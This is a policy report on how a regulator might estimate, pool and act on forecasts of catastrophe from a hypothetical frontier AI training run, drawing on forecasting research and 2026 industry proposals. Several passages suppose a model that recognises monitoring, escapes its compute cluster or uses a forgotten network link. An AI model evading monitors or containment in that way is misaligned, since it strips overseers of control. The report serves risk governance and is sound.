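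These questions catch careless, overconfident or technically ignorant forecasters, because the probabilities are moderate and errors are penalised. A member could still forecast every nearer event honestly, collect the bonus, and slant the estimate of catastrophe. The difficulty is in the last step, which is inferring the probability of 10,000 deaths from an escape or a test score.

Members can make shading harder to hide by saying in advance how they would respond to each result. A member who puts the risk at 1%, and says a successful break-out would raise their estimate to 3%, should have to explain why if the break-out succeeds and they stay at 1%. This catches people who change their reasoning to suit a conclusion, but not those who were biased from the start and remain consistent.

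### Reciprocal scoring

Another approach scores forecasters against other people's forecasts instead of the missing outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide skilled forecasters into two groups that have no contact and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. A forecaster who expects the other group to research the question carefully should do the same, because the best guess about that group's median is then the best guess about the truth. The Forecasting Research Institute used this method in its 2022 tournament.

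Rewarding forecasters for agreeing does not guarantee that they will do careful research. Suppose three forecasters must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if they all agree. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. The low-effort outcomes disappear if everyone knows that at least one forecaster will do the work regardless, expects careful research to lead to the same answer, and finds the prize worth the effort.

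In the first experiment, in June 2021, researchers asked people to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including oil prices, temperatures and Covid-19 cases. They randomly assigned 1,284 members of the public to three groups, and 17 superforecasters formed a fourth. The reciprocal group aimed to match the superforecasters' answers. Errors are in standard deviations from the unrewarded group's average, so a more negative figure means a smaller error.

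| Group | People | Median error, central forecast | Median error, full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for accuracy | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reward for matching the outcome | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reward for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters, rewarded for matching the outcome | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as scoring against the real outcome on central forecasts, but slightly worse on the full range, which also tested how well people judged their own uncertainty. Judging uncertainty well is important for rare events, and none of the questions was about the probability of one.

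In the second experiment, in August 2020, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted how American Covid-19 deaths would change under 13 policies. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. But their combined median forecast for 2020, assuming no change of policy, was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was almost 379,000. They expected about 110,000 deaths in 2021, and almost 317,000 people died in the first nine months of that year. Reciprocal scoring can't detect an error that both teams make. Of the 19 participants who completed a survey afterwards, seven said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their true beliefs, by 15% on average. The paper is a preprint that had not been peer reviewed.

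Reciprocal scoring lets the regulator pay forecasters without waiting for a catastrophe, even if it refuses the run. Forecasters who exaggerate to steer the decision lose pay, because their estimates will miss the other panel's median. But the method also penalises anyone who knows something the other panel doesn't. If the member who gave Run A a 20% risk expects the other panel to say 1% and reports 1% instead, the regulator never sees the 20% estimate, and the final estimate falls from 1.4% to about 0.8%.

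Karger and colleagues reply that large teams make private information rare. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. For a panel of five, it is 59%. The regulator should therefore ask each member for both a personal estimate and a prediction of the other panel's median. It would use the personal estimates to assess the risk, but pay members according to their predictions. The payment would reward research, though it would no longer penalise a dishonest personal estimate.

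Forecasters can also report one after another. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that may end at random after any report. It pays all but a few forecasters according to how well they predicted the final forecast, which is used in place of the true outcome because the last forecaster has seen the most information.

An ordinary market that settles at its own last price is much less promising. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls such a market a bubble with no fundamental value. Researchers once used this method to settle a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, and its prices proved right 75% of the time. But the traders had expected real results to settle their bets, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how they would have traded if they had known the last price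 would be used instead.

### The surprisingly popular answer

A method that looks for unusual knowledge can offset reciprocal scoring's bias towards common knowledge. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

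When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly answer "yes" and expect nearly everyone to agree. The minority who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect most people to answer "yes". The average prediction for "yes" is therefore higher than the actual vote for it, so the correct answer, "no", is surprisingly popular.

Across 490 items, including state capitals, skin lesions and art prices, the surprisingly popular method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It did best on state capitals, where it cut errors by 48%. The art results are closer to the regulator's problem, because expensive works are rare and people are reluctant to guess that they are looking at one. A typical art professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time.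 The surprisingly popular method chose the higher price category when only about a quarter of them voted for it.

The method chooses between answers and doesn't produce a probability, so the regulator would have to ask a question such as "Does the evidence show that the risk of Run A is above 0.1%?" The method would also need far more than five people. Suppose 14 of 40 specialists (35%) say yes, and the group had predicted, on average, that 20% would. "Yes" is then surprisingly popular, and the regulator should find out what those 14 know.

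They may know nothing special, because a group with a mistaken theory that knows few people share it produces the same pattern as a group with real evidence. Prelec and colleagues accept that the method can only find the answer that best fits the available evidence, which may be misleading. The method can also err in the opposite direction. If worried specialists overestimated how many others shared their view, as worried participants did in the 2022 tournament, the average prediction might rise to 40%, and the method would choose "no" even though nobody's vote had changed.

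People can also cheat by voting yes and predicting that few others will agree. Paying for accurate predictions discourages this, but it won't deter someone who cares more about stopping the run than about the money.

### Rules for the panel

Rules about appointment and procedure can deal with some of the pressures that scoring leaves.

| Rule | Fault it catches | Fault it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed term with no reappointment | Fear of losing the post after an unwelcome estimate | Hope of a later job with a developer |
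| The same pay whatever the estimate | Direct financial reward for one answer | Strong views about AI, and laziness |
| Disclosure of interests | Shares, grants and jobs the regulator didn't know about | The bias those interests cause |
| Sealed first estimates | Deference, and tactical replies to other people's numbers | Agreements made beforehand |
| A second panel working separately | One panel's slips, or pressure on its integrator | Errors in evidence that both panels share |

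A term of about five years would outlast most political pressure over a single run. Banning forecasters from working for any frontier developer for two years afterwards would make them less tempted to please a future employer, but it would also deter some technical experts, whose best job offers come from those companies.

The regulator should pay members for the whole term instead of for each day's work. An approved run needs months of monitoring and a refused one needs none, so daily pay would reward members for approving runs. A flat salary gives members no reason to work hard, so the regulator could add a bonus for accurately forecasting nearer events or the other panel's estimates.

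Disclosure must also cover non-financial interests, such as public campaigning for or against AI development. But disclosure can backfire. In an experiment by Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), managers who suspected manipulation in a prediction market trusted its prices less and made worse decisions, even when nobody was manipulating it. A regulator that reads a long list of interests may similarly discount a sound estimate. Large interests should therefore disqualify a member, leaving only minor ones to disclose.

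Sealing the first estimates protects against groupthink, and in theory it also helps keep forecasters honest. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) proves that, under certain technical conditions, strict honesty is possible without a lottery if people report at the same time and can't see each other's answers. Nobody then knows which way the decision will go, so each person still sees every option as possible. The incentive for honesty weakens when the decision is easy to guess. Four of the five forecasts for Run A were above the limit, and a member who expected that would have known that the regulator would probably refuse the run and leave the forecast unscored.

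The second panel should have its own integrator and no contact with the first until both have reported. If one panel reports 1.4% and the other 0.05%, the regulator should find out why they differ before it decides. Agreement is less informative, since both panels may have trusted the same flawed attack test, much as both Covid-19 teams expected too few deaths. The regulator could commission another attack test and show its results only to the second panel. The panels would then share fewer mistakes, but they would find it harder to predict each other's estimates, so reciprocal scores would be a weaker measure of their skill.

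## Turning the probability into a decision

The panel has put the risk of Run A at 1.4%, and the regulator must now approve, refuse or postpone the run. It can't decide from the evidence file alone, because the decision also depends on what the run is worth, what would be lost by delaying it, and how much danger the public should have to bear for a private company's project.

### Who sets the limit

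Forecasters are no better than anyone else at judging how many deaths a new medicine is worth. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) identifies three value judgements behind any limit on risk: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of precautions should count, and whether it is worse to stop a safe project or to allow a dangerous one. If the same panel estimated the risk and made these judgements, it could get the decision it wanted by adjusting either the estimate or the judgements, and outsiders would not know which it had adjusted.

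AI companies already make the same judgements whenever they start a training run or release a model, though rarely publicly. Koessler and colleagues prefer that regulators make them, because regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives when the harm would fall on people outside the company. A legislature could write the limit into law, or state the principles and let the regulator choose a figure after consulting the public.

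Whoever sets the limit should do so before seeing the estimate. A company that has already spent billions on a model has a strong incentive to decide that the estimated risk is acceptable. Officials who have promised the public a national AI industry have the same incentive.

### Limits that decide directly and limits that set capability thresholds

A risk threshold can affect a decision in two ways. The direct way, which is usual in other industries, is to compare the estimated risk with the limit. If the estimate is too high, the organisation adds safety measures and estimates again, until the risk is low enough or it abandons the project. The regulator would see that 1.4% exceeds its limit of 0.1% and tell the developer to improve the containment.

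When officials use a risk threshold indirectly, they use it to choose capability thresholds, and staff then make most decisions by testing AI models. Suppose a risk model gives a 0.05% chance of catastrophe if an AI model can break into only moderately defended systems, and 0.6% if it can break into well-defended ones. Stronger containment lowers the 0.6% to 0.08%. A regulator with a limit of 0.1% would then require the stronger containment for any AI model that can break into well-defended systems. US nuclear regulators use their safety goals in a similar way, to judge which general requirements power plants need.

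Koessler and colleagues recommend relying mainly on the indirect use for now. Their main reason is that tests of a model's capabilities are much more reliable than estimates of the harm that would follow. They would let a risk estimate inform a decision, for example by triggering extra tests or a notice to the regulator, but they oppose a strict rule based on the estimate alone until estimates improve.

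They still want companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. Companies mostly choose capability thresholds by asking whether a model could cause great harm, not how likely that harm is. One company's cyber threshold might therefore correspond to a 1% risk and its biological threshold to a 0.01% risk, and the company would spend its safety budget in the wrong place. This concern applies widely because every company policy in METR's 2024 review used capability thresholds.

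The advice fits Run A less well than it fits the release of a finished model. Tests of the pretrained model can't show what four months of reinforcement learning will add, so the regulator would have to compare a forecast of the finished model's abilities with a capability threshold. The indirect use also moves the uncertainty about harm into the risk model that officials used to set the threshold, where fewer people will look for it. A decision made before the run therefore has to rely more heavily on a direct estimate, despite its flaws.

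A direct limit also gives a developer a reason to produce low estimates. As one remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest having different people estimate each step towards a disaster, so that nobody can easily manipulate the overall estimate. But separate assessors may miss a cause common to several steps unless each assumes that the earlier steps have already happened.

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

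Regulators in older industries have put numbers on acceptable risk for decades. Koessler and colleagues collected these examples:

| Industry | What the limit covers | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
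| Dutch nuclear power | An accident that kills 10 people | 1 in 100,000 per year |
| Dutch nuclear power | An accident that kills 100 people | 1 in 10 million per year |

The Dutch limit falls a hundredfold each time the number of deaths rises tenfold, because the regulator considers one large accident worse than many small ones with the same total. For 10,000 deaths, the formula gives a limit of 1 in 100 billion per year. Run A's limit is 0.1% over almost three years, which is about 35 million times looser per year.

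The British limit leads to the opposite conclusion, because it concerns one person's chance of dying. If Run A has a 0.1% chance of killing 10,000 of the world's 8 billion people, a randomly chosen person's risk is about 1 in 800 million. Even at the panel's 1.4%, the risk to each person would be far below the level that British regulators find broadly acceptable. The Dutch type of limit seems more appropriate for Run A, because people fear a single event that kills many. But no forecaster could support a claim that the probability of such an event is as low as 1 in 100 billion.

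Official limits on the risk of large accidents also vary widely. The risk of an accident that kills 1,000 people is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year under a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, but above 1 in a billion per year under a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels. Most regulators seem to have copied another industry's figure, and few have systematically analysed the costs and benefits. An AI regulator that copied a figure would have to explain why it chose that industry.

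The aviation limit is also hard to apply to a training run because it is set per hour of flight. A four-month run lasts about 2,900 hours, so a run that met the limit in every hour would have about a 3 in a million chance of catastrophe. But an aircraft stops being dangerous when it lands, while somebody could steal the weights from Run A and use them years later. A crash also usually kills no more than a few hundred people, and engineers have failure records for aircraft parts. The harm from Run A has no natural ceiling, and its developer has no comparable records.

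Benefits may also be harder to measure in AI than in shipping. Maritime regulators studied aviation to work out how much benefit should justify one expected death, and they measured that benefit by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues doubt that revenue would work for AI, because it may not reflect the value of a scientific discovery.

### The break-even probability

Instead of borrowing a limit, the regulator can calculate the risk at which a delay becomes worth its cost. If a delay costs C, removes a share r of the risk, and the average catastrophe does harm H, the delay pays when

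p × r × H > C, or p > C ÷ (r × H)

where p is the probability of catastrophe without the delay. Suppose that delaying Run A for six months would cost $20 billion in lost benefits, and that better containment would halve the chance of a harm worth $2 trillion. The break-even probability is 20 ÷ (0.5 × 2,000), or 2%.

A delay costs $20 billion. At the panel's pooled estimate of 1.4%, it prevents $14 billion of expected harm, so the run should go ahead. At 5.3%, the arithmetic mean of the same five forecasts, it prevents $53 billion and is clearly worthwhile. A delay is also worthwhile at the trimmed mean of 2.2%, but not at the median of 1%. Because the decision depends on the pooling rule, the regulator has to choose the rule before it sees the forecasts.

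It has to fix the other inputs too, because they can change the answer just as easily.

| Assumption changed | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| The delay costs $12 billion | 1.2% |
| The delay removes only a tenth of the risk | 10% |
| The average catastrophe does $10 trillion of harm | 0.4% |

At the pooled estimate of 1.4%, a delay is worthwhile if it costs $12 billion instead of $20 billion. The developer will probably supply the cost figure and has an incentive to overstate it, so an economist with no stake in the run should check it. Forecasters should separately estimate how much of the risk a delay would remove, because waiting six months achieves little unless the developer uses the time to improve the containment.

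The formula also shows how much harm a regulator must expect from a catastrophe to justify a fixed limit. A regulator that delays any run with a risk above 0.1%, when a delay would halve the risk, is acting as though a catastrophe would do 2,000 times as much harm as the delay. If the delay costs $20 billion, the implied harm is $40 trillion. Legislators who disagree with that figure should change the limit, raising it if they think the figure is too high and lowering it if they think it is too low.

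### When the harm is extinction

The $2 trillion was an average over all catastrophes that kill at least 10,000 people. If any of them could end in human extinction, the average may be much higher. At $10 million a life, 8 billion deaths would be a loss of $80,000 trillion, hundreds of times the world's yearly economic output. If the same $20 billion delay would halve the risk of a loss that size, the break-even probability falls to 1 in 2 million.

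Even a remote chance of extinction would then account for most of the expected harm. Suppose only one catastrophe in 10,000 leads to extinction. The risk of extinction from Run A is 1.4% of 1 in 10,000, or about 1 in 700,000, and it contributes $112 billion of expected harm, compared with $28 billion from all other catastrophes. The decision would depend almost entirely on the 1 in 10,000 figure, which nobody knows how to estimate.

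The price is also doubtful. Economists get figures like $10 million from what people pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their own risk of death. Those choices are little evidence of what everybody's survival is worth, and they leave out the people who would otherwise be born later. Someone who counts future generations fully might want a price thousands of times higher. Treating the loss as infinite doesn't help either. Refusing a run might also carry a tiny chance of extinction, for example if a more careless company trains the model instead, so the regulator would be comparing one infinite loss with another.

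A more workable approach is to leave money out and compare the probability of extinction with and without the run. If forecasters say 0.020% with Run A and 0.015% without it, the run adds a 1 in 20,000 chance of extinction. Legislators would have to say openly whether any benefit justifies that. They could set a separate limit for extinction, far below the limit for other catastrophes, and require any precaution that would noticeably reduce the risk at a cost the industry could afford.

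Such a limit would be hard to apply. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median probability that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2030 was 200 times the superforecasters'. If the limit fell between those two probabilities, the choice of panel members would determine the decision.

### Four ways to use the estimate

The regulator could compare the estimate with a fixed limit, sort runs into bands by estimated risk, make the developer prove that the run is safe enough, or pass the estimate to a minister as advice.

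| Use | What happens to Run A at 1.4% | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of 0.1% | The regulator refuses it | A tiny change in an estimate can reverse a decision |
| Review above 0.1%, refusal above 2% | The developer must add safeguards and apply again | The two sides may bargain over what is enough |
| Burden of proof on the developer | The regulator refuses it until the developer makes its case | No new kind of run may ever pass |
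| Advice to a minister | The minister decides and publishes reasons | Political pressure |

A fixed limit is predictable, and it makes officials act on the estimate. It also demands more from the forecasters than any other use of the estimate, since the decision depends on whether their number is above or below the limit.

The estimate can be less precise if risks are sorted into bands. Many industries set two limits. A risk above the higher limit is unacceptable, and a risk between the two must be reduced by the operator until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, which comes from a British law of 1974, an operator can stop adding precautions when their cost would be grossly disproportionate to their benefit. Critics call the test vague and say it can stifle innovation.

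Suppose a better monitoring system would cost $500 million and cut the risk of Run A from 1.4% to 0.9%. With $2 trillion at stake, the reduction would be worth $10 billion, so the developer would have to install the system. A further change that cost $15 billion and cut the risk from 0.9% to 0.8% would be worth only $2 billion, and the developer could reasonably decline it.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is weak, because the side that bears it would probably lose. For Run A, either the developer would have to show that the forecaster who said 20% is wrong, or the government would have to show that the forecaster who said 0.1% is wrong, and neither could easily do so.

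A draft bill that Anthropic shared with members of Congress in October 2026 would put the burden on the government. According to the law firm Baker Botts in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Department of Commerce could act, and only by asking a federal judge to halt the model. Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026) adds that the department would need to show an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. It would also have to explain why a milder measure would not work.

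Neither Baker Botts nor Exame reports how probable a risk must be to count as imminent, so a judge would presumably have to decide whether 1.4% was enough. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the draft lets developers write and relax their own safety criteria. A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict models by emergency order.

The last option keeps the final decision with somebody voters can remove. A minister who allows Run A despite an estimate above the limit should have to say, before the run starts, whether they think the panel has overestimated the risk or the run is worth the risk. The panel can publicly answer the first claim, which is about facts, and Parliament can question the minister about the second, which is about values. Without this rule, a minister could approve every run a favoured company proposed and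 cite the uncertainty of the forecasts as the reason.

Bands look like the best choice for Run A, with the burden of proof in the middle band on the developer, because the developer knows the most about the cluster and can do the most to improve it. The minister could keep the power to override the result in either direction, provided they publish their reasons. However, allowing review of runs with an estimated risk of up to 2% is extremely tolerant by the standards of aviation or nuclear power, and legislators might well choose a much lower ceiling.

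### Wide disagreement and estimates close to the limit

The forecasts for Run A range from 0.1% to 20%. If the limit is 0.1%, this spread doesn't affect the decision, because every pooling rule gives a result above the limit. But if the limit is 2%, the decision depends on which rule is used, because some give results above the limit and others below. The regulator could formally require a review whenever the rules it listed in advance disagree about the decision.

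The two possible mistakes also have very different costs. In the break-even example, delaying the run when the true risk is 0.1% wastes $19 billion, because the delay costs $20 billion and prevents only $1 billion of expected harm. Going ahead when the true risk is 20% loses $180 billion. If the regulator believes that either the lowest or the highest forecaster is right, a delay is worthwhile when the highest has more than about a 10% chance of being right. This reasoning gives a minority view much more influence than a vote would.

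The regulator should first ask whether any quick test could change its decision. The forecaster who said 20% promised to go below 5% if a repeat of the attack test, using a model that can recognise monitoring, produced no escape from the cluster. If that forecaster moved to 5% and nobody else changed, the pooled estimate would fall from 1.4% to about 1.1%, which would not change the decision under a 2% limit. The test is worth doing mainly because a successful escape might make every forecaster multiply their odds by four, which would raise the pooled estimate to 5.5% and stop the run.

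Estimates close to the limit need different treatment. Nobody can reliably tell a risk of 0.09% from one of 0.12%, so a regulator with a 0.1% limit could define a border zone, perhaps from 0.03% to 0.3%. A run in this zone would go to a second panel or need one extra safeguard. Forecasters and developers would have less to gain by nudging an estimate across an edge of the zone than across a single limit, because crossing the edge leads to a review instead of a refusal.

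### Appeals

A developer should be able to appeal if the file contained a factual error, the panel broke its own procedure, or important evidence has appeared since. It shouldn't be able to appeal merely because it wants a lower number, or it could keep asking for new panels until one gave the answer it wanted. If random differences between panels give each new one a 20% chance of reporting a risk below the limit, a developer with three attempts has a 49% chance of getting at least one such estimate. The regulator can prevent this by combining each new panel's estimate with the earlier ones. The same rule should apply when a developer makes a trivial change to its plan and applies again.

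The run should wait while the appeal is under way, since a decision after the training has finished is useless. The regulator should have to answer within a set number of weeks, out of fairness to the developer. Outsiders also need a right of appeal. If only developers can challenge decisions, the regulator will learn that approving a run causes it less trouble than refusing one. A court can check that the regulator followed its procedure and gave reasons, but judges are not well qualified to replace the panel's probability with their own.

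### Resuming after a pause

The regulator should write the conditions for resuming a paused run into the original permission, because the pressure to restart grows with every week that expensive computers sit idle. The developer should have to explain what went wrong and fix it, and someone outside the company should check the fix. The panel would then give a new estimate of the risk of resuming.

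Suppose extra safeguards have cut the risk of Run A to 0.5% and the regulator has allowed it to start. In week six, a monitor catches the model using a forgotten network link, the estimate rises to 3%, and the run stops. After the developer removes the link, the panel should still put the risk above 0.5%, perhaps at 0.9%, because the attack test missed this link and may have missed others.

The limit for restarting should also be lower than the limit for stopping. If the run stops when the estimate passes 2% and restarts as soon as it drops to 1.9%, small changes in the estimate could stop and restart it repeatedly. A restart limit of 1% would prevent this. Mowshowitz asks who decides whether company risk reports are good enough. For a restart, the panel and the outside checker would decide, instead of the developer. A pause doesn't bring the risk to zero, since thieves can still steal saved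 checkpoints.

Anthropic is setting conditions of this kind for itself. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company has postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January 2027 to improve security and alignment, and will postpone it again if the company itself judges the improvements insufficient.

### A shared budget for several runs

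A limit on the risk of each run doesn't limit the total risk. If a regulator approves ten independent runs, each with a 1% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. Few people would knowingly accept that total, even though each approval might look reasonable on its own.

The regulator can start from the total and work backwards. If the most it will accept from all runs in a year is T, and it expects n equally risky, independent runs, each run may have a risk of

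p = 1 − (1 − T)^(1/n)

which is close to T ÷ n when T is small. A total of 1% shared among ten runs allows each one about 0.1%. With forty runs, the limit for each would have to fall to about 0.025%.

Without a shared budget, a developer could also split its work to get under the limit. If Run A has a 1.4% risk spread evenly over four months, each month has a risk of about 0.35%. Four separate one-month applications would all pass a limit of 0.5%, though the total risk would still be 1.4%.

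American rocket regulators used to apply a separate limit of 30 in a million to each of three dangers from a launch: explosive debris, toxic gas and the blast wave. They replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is about the sum of the old limits. A launch company could then accept slightly more danger from debris if it reduced the danger from toxic gas. A single limit for Run A would similarly cover cyberattacks, pathogens and loss of control.

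Ten independent runs with a 1% risk each would have a total risk of 9.6%, but runs are unlikely to be independent. If all ten use the same alignment method, and almost all the risk comes from that method failing, the total could be much closer to 1%, though several models might then fail at once. The panel should therefore directly estimate the chance that at least one approved run causes a catastrophe. It also has to include older models, because the risk from a run continues for as long as somebody might misuse its weights.

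Somebody also has to divide the budget. Giving it to whoever applies first would reward haste, which the regulator wants to discourage. An auction would favour rich companies, but it would give all of them a reason to make their runs safer, since a developer that halved its risk would need to buy only half as much of the budget. Foreign runs add to the danger even though their developers don't apply for a share, so a national regulator might reserve some of the budget for them.

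### The proposals of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for limits on frontier AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a law with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and control of the overall pace of development. He thinks the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it, and that the right choices can make it very small. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a "fixed, random probability of disaster".

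The risk is still worth estimating. The question about Run A already specifies the developer's safeguards, and the panel could answer it again assuming stronger ones. The difference between the two probabilities would show how much the developer's choices matter.

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the five principles in more detail. Companies would have to assess risk whenever they start training a new frontier model, start using it internally, or release it. Regulators could block any training, internal use or release that posed an unacceptable risk. They could also block a model that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency would choose those thresholds, and Amodei suggests no values for them.

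A regulator could therefore use a probability in two places in Amodei's proposal, although he doesn't ask for one in either. The regulator needs some standard for "unacceptable", and a final estimate could supply that standard directly. The regulator could also use a risk limit to decide where to set the capability thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues recommend.

His speed limit does not require a risk estimate. A much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before its developer could use it to build its successors, and the agency could extend the wait. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) notes that Anthropic itself plans to try a wait of only 14 days. A fixed wait is easy to enforce, but it applies equally to a model with a 0.01% risk and one with a 5% risk.

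Critics disagree with Amodei about how much caution is enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and probably an agreement with China. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Congressman Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control. "Very small" could mean 1% or one in a million. If each side gave a figure, readers could see how much of the disagreement is about the danger and how much is about what the public should accept.

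OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes two principles. The first limits how intelligent AI may become relative to people, though the limit could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. OpenAI wants this limit even for AI that behaves exactly as its developers intend, because people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. The second requires developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

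The second principle places the burden of proof on the developer, as the regulator might for Run A. But OpenAI gives no probability of harm at which safeguards become sufficient, and accepts that applying the standards will take some judgement. A final estimate could fill that gap. It would be less useful for the first principle, because OpenAI says society should decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. According to InfoCom's report on the proposal, OpenAI also doesn't say how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do.

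OpenAI would base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, alongside other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the same measure a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n words that actually come next, then

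perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n)

A model that gives every correct word a 10% chance has a perplexity of 10, and raising that chance to 20% lowers the perplexity to 5, so lower is better. Perplexity takes little computation to measure and changes smoothly as models improve. But Pachocki concedes that it is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code.

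Perplexity can miss large gains in skill, which is a serious problem for Run A. The developer has finished pretraining, so it already knows how well the model predicts text. The regulator is worried about what four months of reinforcement learning will add, such as skill at long hacking tasks, and a model could get much better at these tasks while its perplexity hardly changed.
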